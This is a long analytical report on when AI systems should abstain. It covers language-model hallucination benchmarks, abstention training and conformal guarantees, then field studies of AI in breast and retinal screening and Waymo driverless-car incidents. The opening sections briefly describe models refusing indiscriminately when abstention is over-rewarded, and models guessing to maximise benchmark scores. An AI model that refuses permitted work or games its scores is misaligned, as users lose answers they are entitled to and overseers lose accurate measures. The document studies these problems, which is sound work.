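Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that strong rewards for abstention can lead models to refuse indiscriminately, and that models may overfit because few benchmarks reward abstention. These are objections to rewarding abstention, and the calculation itself is correct. But it shows only what would maximize a score, not how much of a model's guessing comes from pursuing that score. The decline in Tülu 3 after training on verifiable answers is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

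Some benchmarks have already changed their grading. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, began scoring each question in its Decision Index from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, and the model's confidence determines how far from 50 the score is. In one of the index's tests, the firm also added an option to decline and varied the option's wording so that a model can't rely on recognizing one fixed phrase.

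### How often current models guess

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The researchers instructed each model to answer only if confident and told it that abstaining was better than being wrong. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new questions, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

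The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Because correct answers are excluded, a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

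In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

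Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply about 65% right answers and 17% wrong ones. The table uses the same arithmetic for the Gemini models, whose accuracy the firm gives directly or by comparison. The table's last column leaves out partly correct answers.

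| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. It is unclear from the figures whether Argon is better at separating right answers from wrong ones or just more cautious, because they don't include how many of the questions it declined it would have answered correctly.

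Comparing successive models is also difficult, because the rate is calculated over different questions for each. Suppose an old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, for a rate of 50%. If its successor gets 70 right and 18 wrong, it makes fewer mistakes, but its rate rises to 60%. The increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't by itself mean that the newer model gives more wrong answers.

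Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Although accuracy has twice the weight, guessing often lowers a model's score. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest earns 6 + 5 = 11 points. If it guessed on the rest and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would be 100%, so it would earn only 8 points.

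### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model to abstain instead of applying a threshold to its answers. R-Tuning trains a model to answer "I don't know" to training questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scale as the *AA-Omniscience* index. The more recent UCPO adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

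Zhang and colleagues point out that such training can reduce errors by improving the model's answers or by improving its choice of which ones to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong, and corrects a net 5 of its other errors. It now makes 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors on 70 answers, a selective risk of 16%. Without the 5 corrections, the risk would be 23%.

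They measured both effects with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model had answered 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrongly. When the original model instead abstained on answers with high semantic entropy, at the same coverage, the figure was 85%. With the simplest score based on token probabilities, it was only 59%. TruthRL's advantage over a good threshold therefore came from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain.

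This suggests training a model only for accuracy and applying a threshold afterward. The table compares the approaches' average selective risk. Each row uses the coverage of the method in the first column.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
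| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A probe on the accuracy-trained model did best on average, although TruthRL did better in some individual comparisons. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training.

Abstention training also gives users little control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, but in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. This complicates the argument about incentives, because changing the reward should change when guessing is the better choice, yet it hardly changed how often these small models answered. With a threshold, by contrast, users can make the same model answer more or fewer questions as needed.

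Both approaches lose a similar number of usable answers. The original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined. At 50% coverage, that is 8 lost answers per 100 questions. About a quarter of the answers that TruthRL did give were still wrong. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and tasks that involve searching for information to future work.

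### Conformal guarantees for free text

Standard conformal prediction is hard to apply to free text because there is no fixed list of possible answers. One workaround builds the prediction set from repeated samples, but the model may never produce the right answer, and this limits the hit rate just as missing labels do for a classifier. Consistent errors by the model cause the same problem here as for semantic entropy.

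Another approach uses conformal calibration to decide whether to answer at all. Earlier work by Yadkori and colleagues limits the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Like Rejectron's limit on errors, this one counts declined questions too, so it can hide a high selective risk when coverage is low. Xu and colleagues instead aim to guarantee the accuracy of the answers that the system gives. Their method works as follows:

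1. Run the model on calibration questions with known answers, and compute an uncertainty score for each response, for instance from its token probabilities.
2. Choose the share of questions that the system should answer, and set the threshold at the corresponding rank of the scores.
3. Use the number of right answers below the threshold to compute a lower bound on accuracy.

Suppose the model gets 499 of 999 calibration questions right. A team that wants to answer 60% of questions sets the threshold at the 600th lowest score, and 420 of the 499 right answers fall at or below it. The guaranteed coverage is between 60% and 60.1%, leaving ties aside. The bound on accuracy is

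(0.84 / 0.601) × (499 / 999) ≈ 70%,

where 0.84 is the share of right answers that the threshold keeps, 420/500 after the usual conformal correction. The system withholds 399 answers, of which 79 were right, so one in five refusals is unnecessary.

The guarantee on coverage follows from the standard ranking argument, but the guarantee on accuracy is weaker than it looks. The proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, 499/999, as its true accuracy, although it is only a sample estimate. The resulting bound is almost exactly the accuracy observed among the accepted calibration answers, 420/600, with no margin for sampling error. With 600 answers, chance alone could easily make the true accuracy 2 percentage points lower. Geifman and El-Yaniv's certificate for selective risk includes a margin for this error. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on simple factual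 questions, accuracy did stay above the calculated bound over a wide range of thresholds.

Xu and colleagues also propose an uncertainty score that measures how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. They reason that an answer is more reliable if stored knowledge contributed to it. Across six datasets, this score gave the highest average accuracy among the answers, but that was only 75%.

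Both guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's certificate, accuracy can fall below the bound if this assumption fails, for example if users start asking about recent events and the model confidently gives outdated answers.

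## Field studies of abstaining systems in medicine

Screening programs for breast cancer and eye disease have used abstaining systems on hundreds of thousands of patients. Many of these systems follow a referral design, in which the software classifies high-confidence cases and refers the rest to clinicians. Suppose a model scores breast X-rays from 0 (unsuspicious) to 1 (highly suspicious), with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. It labels a scan scoring 0.04 normal and one scoring 0.95 suspicious, and it refers a scan scoring 0.5 to a clinician. This design suits screening because most scans are normal and a doubtful one can wait for a specialist.

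### Breast screening in Germany

PRAIM, the largest study of this kind when it appeared, tested a cautious version of the design in Germany's national screening program. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues analyzed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this program, two radiologists independently read every scan. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

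The software, made by Vara, left every decision to the radiologists. It tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" in their worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it had a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without help, and if they saw nothing suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining scans got neither a tag nor an alert. The thresholds came from older scans, on which the software tagged about 60% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. In the study, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, so the thresholds carried over fairly well.

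At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women, who formed the AI group. The safety net had these effects in that group:

| Stage | Scans |
|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious and got an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

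About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, or 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become invasive. The rate of invasive cancers was only slightly higher with AI, at 5.2 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, and the difference could be due to chance.

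A confident mistake by the software would do the most harm on a scan it tagged normal. Radiologists also read these scans and found cancer in 45 of 262,055, or about one in 5,800. The true number of cancers is probably higher, because any that the software and both radiologists missed would come to light only later. In the AI group, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert, and the tag may have made them less watchful.

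Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans the software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But the calculation can count a cancer as missed by the software only if a radiologist found it.

### What the radiologists' choices did to the comparison

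In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, so scans weren't assigned to the two groups at random. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software could enlarge all four views at once and made consensus conferences easier.

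As a result, 59.4% of the scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Nearly all the cancers were in scans without the tag. If AI support had made no difference, the AI group should have had about 13% fewer cancers per 1,000 women than the control group, but before any adjustment it had about 8% more.

Because of this behavior, Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it, and gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. When they replaced the AI with a placebo in the analysis, the difference between the groups was only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't exclude a bias more than half as large as the reported benefit. The adjustment also can't correct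 for factors the study didn't record, such as a radiologist's impression that a scan looked easy.

### Randomized and paired trials

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so a person still read every scan. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more detected cancers.

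MASAI's paper in *The Lancet*, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), also counts the cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial supports the claim that AI-supported reading misses no more cancers than double reading, but the numbers are too small to show that it misses fewer.

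A Spanish trial went further and let the software decide low-risk scans alone. cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* reports that 31,301 women had ordinary mammograms, and that the researchers applied both standard double reading and the AI strategy to the same scans. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised both cancer detection and recalls by about 15%, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Because radiologists also read the low-risk scans under the standard strategy, the researchers could identify cancers that radiologists found and the software had passed as normal, but they could not immediately identify cancers that both missed.

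Such trials are still a minority. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies covering about a million examinations, 11 studies simulated the use of AI on stored scans. A much larger trial in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that recruitment is under way.

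### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

An abstention can do more harm than taking up a few minutes of a specialist's time. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google supplied a system meant to give a result within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

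The system rejected photographs below a quality threshold as "ungradable", since blur or darkness can hide signs of disease. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures and were frustrated when the system rejected pictures they thought showed a healthy eye. Slow connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports upload times of 60 to 90 seconds per image, and one nurse said only ten patients got through in the first two hours of a morning.

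The national goal was to screen 60% of people with diabetes, or 2.7 million people, every year. If the system rejected one patient in five, it would create 540,000 extra referrals a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. A strict quality threshold protects the accuracy of the answers the system gives, but in Chow's terms it gives rejections a low penalty, even though they placed a heavy burden on these clinics.

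The research team made rejections less burdensome for patients without changing the threshold. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images together with the patient's medical records, and that patients were no longer referred automatically, which spared some of them an unnecessary trip.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. Accuracy was not the main problem, since the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and had a similar false-alarm rate. Altogether, 31.5% of patients got a referral for suspected disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

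### The same problem after 600,000 patients

Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India, and rejected images remain a problem. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had ophthalmologists grade photographs from a random sample of 4,537 patients. The system had rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). The ophthalmologists could therefore grade at least 351 of the photographs that the system had rejected.

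The system also rejected photographs from older patients more often, at 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. Cataracts and pupils that don't open fully may explain the difference, but the study had no data to confirm this. Clinics tried up to three photographs per eye and then used eye drops to widen the pupils, so these figures may already reflect attempts to get a better picture.

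Among the photographs it accepted, the system correctly graded 97% of the severe cases and rated the other four as moderate, which still led to a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore report that it missed none of the severe cases. The sample contained only 146 such cases, so a true miss rate of up to about 2% is still plausible. It also included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. The quality threshold favors accuracy over coverage, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle choose its own.

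### How people decide after a system abstains

Referral helps only if the person who receives the case gets it right. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people recruited online, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs on which an AI model had abstained. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's best guess was right for half of them. They varied whether participants learned that the model had abstained and whether they saw its guess. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures in the last row are calculated from averages in the paper.

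| | Not told of the abstention | Told of the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Guess hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Guess shown | 56.5% | 59.0% |

Participants were more accurate when told that the system had abstained and less accurate when shown its guess. They did worst when they saw a wrong guess and weren't told about the abstention. In that case they were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

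The guess did more harm than good because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing the guess, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A correct guess could help only a few participants because many already agreed with it, and the wrong guesses came on photographs where participants were less sure and easier to mislead.

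This overlap weakens the safety case for referral. In the data used to design the system, individual volunteers had labeled 96.1% of photographs correctly, but the participants labeled only about 60% of these deliberately difficult ones correctly. A hospital that expects clinicians to be as accurate on referred cases as on ordinary ones will overestimate how well the system and clinicians work together.

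The participants were not clinicians, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every setting. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when told of the abstention, but otherwise responded somewhat differently. The researchers suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, although they didn't measure how long people took. If so, the effect could fade for a radiologist who sees such notices all day. Clinicians may also be open to influence. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which incorrect advice presented as coming from an AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

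PRAIM's safety net reduces this risk because it shows no alert until the radiologist has made a first judgment. Its "normal" tag increases the risk because it is visible before the radiologist opens the scan.

### Unfamiliar conditions

These studies mostly test ambiguous cases of a familiar disease and poor-quality images. A system that abstains only on these could miss a disease that was absent from its training data. The breast-screening software in PRAIM scores how suspicious a scan looks, not how much it resembles the training data, so a rare tumor that looks like healthy tissue could get a confident "normal". A quality filter would accept a sharp photograph of an eye disease that the system had never learned to recognize.

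Even very large studies contain few such cases. If a condition affects one woman in 100,000, PRAIM would have included about five women with it, too few to estimate how often the software misses it. The eye studies were not designed to measure how often the software misses such cases. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded patients with other eye diseases that already required a referral. Brant and colleagues kept patients with other diseases but graded the photographs only for diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina. Some of the Indian clinics relied on the photographs without a full eye examination, so the photographs might have been the only chance to detect a different disease.

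Running a system on live cases can reveal a change that affects many scans at once. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that ran on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites without influencing care. The new data differed enough from the older scans that the thresholds needed recalibrating. Such monitoring can protect against a new scanner or a different patient population, but it won't identify one woman with an unusual tumor. A hospital can't assume that a standard OOD detector would do so either, given how much ink color mattered in the skin-image experiments.

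A model can also learn to abstain on unfamiliar patients. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* penalizes the model during training for every part of the input space where it answers, including parts with no training data. The rarer a type of patient is in the data, the more accurate the model has to be for answering to outweigh the penalty. The method improved accuracy on stored intensive-care records, but the experiment didn't test how clinicians would handle the abstentions.

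Random checks don't depend on any score. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an English evaluation of a design in which people assess every case that the software marks as diseased and a random 10% of those it marks as healthy. Suppose one in 10,000 of the patients it clears is cleared wrongly because their disease was missing from its training data. Among a million cleared patients, there would be 100 such errors, and human graders would see about ten. If the graders look for more than diabetic retinopathy, they could discover a kind of mistake that nobody foresaw, but the other 90 or so patients would still be wrongly cleared.

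## Incident records from driverless cars

A driverless car in traffic has to do something while it waits for advice, whereas a clinic can hold a doubtful photograph until a specialist has time. Driverless cars also meet whatever is in the street, and some of their mistakes appear in public records. Most of the recent American cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, which runs driverless taxis.

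### Operating limits, remote assistance and the safe stop

Before a driverless car goes into service, its developer decides where and under what conditions it may drive. These limits, called the operational design domain, might specify districts, road types, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues explain that claims about the car's safety hold only inside the domain, and that it can be hard to tell when the car has left it. For example, rain can become heavier than the designers assumed while the car is still in a permitted district. OOD detection is one way to notice such a change.

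Within the limits, the car can send a question to a person elsewhere, which is called remote assistance. The person gives information or advice, and the software keeps driving. In selective prediction terms, this is deferral, because the car abstains on one question, such as whether a traffic light is working, and a person answers it.

If the car can't continue and no help comes, it should stop somewhere safe. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on engineering society SAE International's scale. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, says in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 system does all the driving within its limits and should manage failures and stop safely on its own.

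The international safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken, for instance because the software misjudges a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous, so unknown hazardous scenarios are a separate category. Developers are supposed to look for these scenarios through testing and then make them safe. An accident also makes an unknown scenario known, but the scenario remains hazardous until someone finds a remedy.

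### A pedestrian with a changing label

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than enough time to stop from about 40 miles per hour. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone.

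The changing label was a sign of uncertainty, much like disagreement among the members of an ensemble. The software had enough information to slow down as a precaution, but it was not designed to use the information that way.

### Too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

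Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute for half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait an hour. Chow's rule for abstaining assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, but here the delay caused by each request depended on how many other cars were also asking for help.

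Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights, so a single dark light was not a novel input. The number of dark lights was unusual, but no single car could detect that from its own intersection. A detector that scores one input at a time would have been unlikely to flag any of them.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether the cars came to a safe stop. Some appeared to halt in intersections and active lanes, and some blocked one another. Smith has argued for years that the SAE scale should set a minimum standard for a safe stop. He thinks a car that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not is arguably better classified as Level 3, which covers systems that rely on a person to take over.

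Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In effect, this lowers the threshold for acting without help, which should shorten the queue. Its effect on safety depends on how often a person's answer had changed what the car was going to do, and Waymo has not reported how often that happened.

### A wrong answer from a person

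According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

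The car had done what a selective predictor should do, stopping under uncertainty and requesting the right information. In theory, asking a mentor for help protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor doesn't cause it, and the Austin case shows how easily that condition can fail in practice.

One remedy would be to combine the person's answer with the car's own evidence. Suppose the car's cameras put the chance of active signals at 70%, and remote staff answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still

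0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%.

Waiting delays the car by a few seconds and a mistake could kill a child, so a car programmed to compare these outcomes would stay where it was and send another request. But giving more weight to the software's assessment also carries a risk. Smith speculates that some cars in San Francisco may have been stuck because their software rejected every recommendation the remote staff could make.

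Earlier school-bus cases had a different cause. Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on because the software had concluded that they might be in the bus's way. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses, but the problem began when a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. The cars recognized the bus but acted on a mistaken conclusion about it, and the report does not mention any request for help.

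Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the fix was adequate, and that most of the known incidents happened after it. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the faulty software was on the road for about two months, compared with about a year since the fix, and the January case shows that a car can make the same visible mistake for another reason.

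### A flood that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The report defines the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" in such cases on faster roads. Detection worked in this incident, but the response failed because slowing down, which gives a car more time to examine a doubtful object, doesn't make deep water passable.

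The same day, Waymo barred the whole fleet from operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, and was still working on a final remedy when it submitted the report in May. The restriction does not depend on the car's ability to judge water, but it also keeps cars off some roads that would have been dry. Waymo could impose it only after learning what to exclude.

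### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes during 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the counts for spring, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives those for autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Temporary freeway restrictions |
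| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway pause, recall and new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | |
| November 9 | 3 | California freeway ban, national pause and another recall |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognize the closures and drove past signs at the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked the closed lanes. The recall report gives two possible causes, a failure to recognize the construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". With the second cause, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

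The June software improved recognition, changed the priorities, and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo resumed freeway rides on July 29. By October, however, its cars were entering construction zones again.

The day after the three entries of November 9, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Hogan was confused on first seeing one but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

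California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of November. The other concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

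Few of these failures fit the strict definition of an unknown unknown. School buses, floods and construction zones are all foreseeable, and Waymo had designed its cars to deal with at least some of them. Its engineers apparently didn't foresee how one rule would interact with another, or how the cars would behave in a particular version of a familiar scene. After April, construction zones in general were a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448, but the first remedy did not make them safe.

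At least 15 of the 24 entries happened on three days. Human drivers might respond differently to the same confusing closure, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake. The 24 entries may therefore represent only a handful of distinct situations. Shared software also has an advantage, because a fleet that reported each entry immediately could keep its other cars away from the site.

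### Waymo's crash record

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo compares its crashes over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

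| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 | about 1,026 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 78 | about 435 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 3 | about 58 |

This is the company's own analysis, but an independent one reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

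The crash record and the incident record are compatible because they measure different things. Passing a stopped school bus, blocking an intersection or driving through roadworks doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something, and in most of the incidents above it didn't. The crash comparison mainly reflects ordinary driving, where attention and patience prevent many accidents. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis also took its human benchmarks from surface streets only, so it provides little evidence about freeways.

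A record of 271 million miles also can't rule out a rare disaster. If an unforeseen situation caused a mass-casualty crash once in a billion miles on average, the chance of at least one by now would be about 24%.

### Why incidents don't give a miss rate

The miss rate of a car's defenses against novelty would be

novel situations handled wrongly / all novel situations encountered.

Incident records include some of the failures needed to calculate this failure rate but almost none of the successes, because a car that handles something strange correctly usually prompts no citation, complaint or news story. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. The cameras that recorded these violations photograph only vehicles that fail to stop, so their records don't show how many stopped buses the cars met. The failure rate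 would be 2.3% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.023% if they had met 100,000. The same gap appeared in the earlier example of rare novel inputs, where the share of flags that were correct depended on how common such inputs were.

The number of recorded failures depends on who is watching. Collisions must be reported by law, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) began with a mandatory crash report. Many other mistakes are recorded only if someone happens to notice them. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation after a media report about a single car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high", partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Austin's buses carry cameras, and a district without them would have recorded fewer cases.

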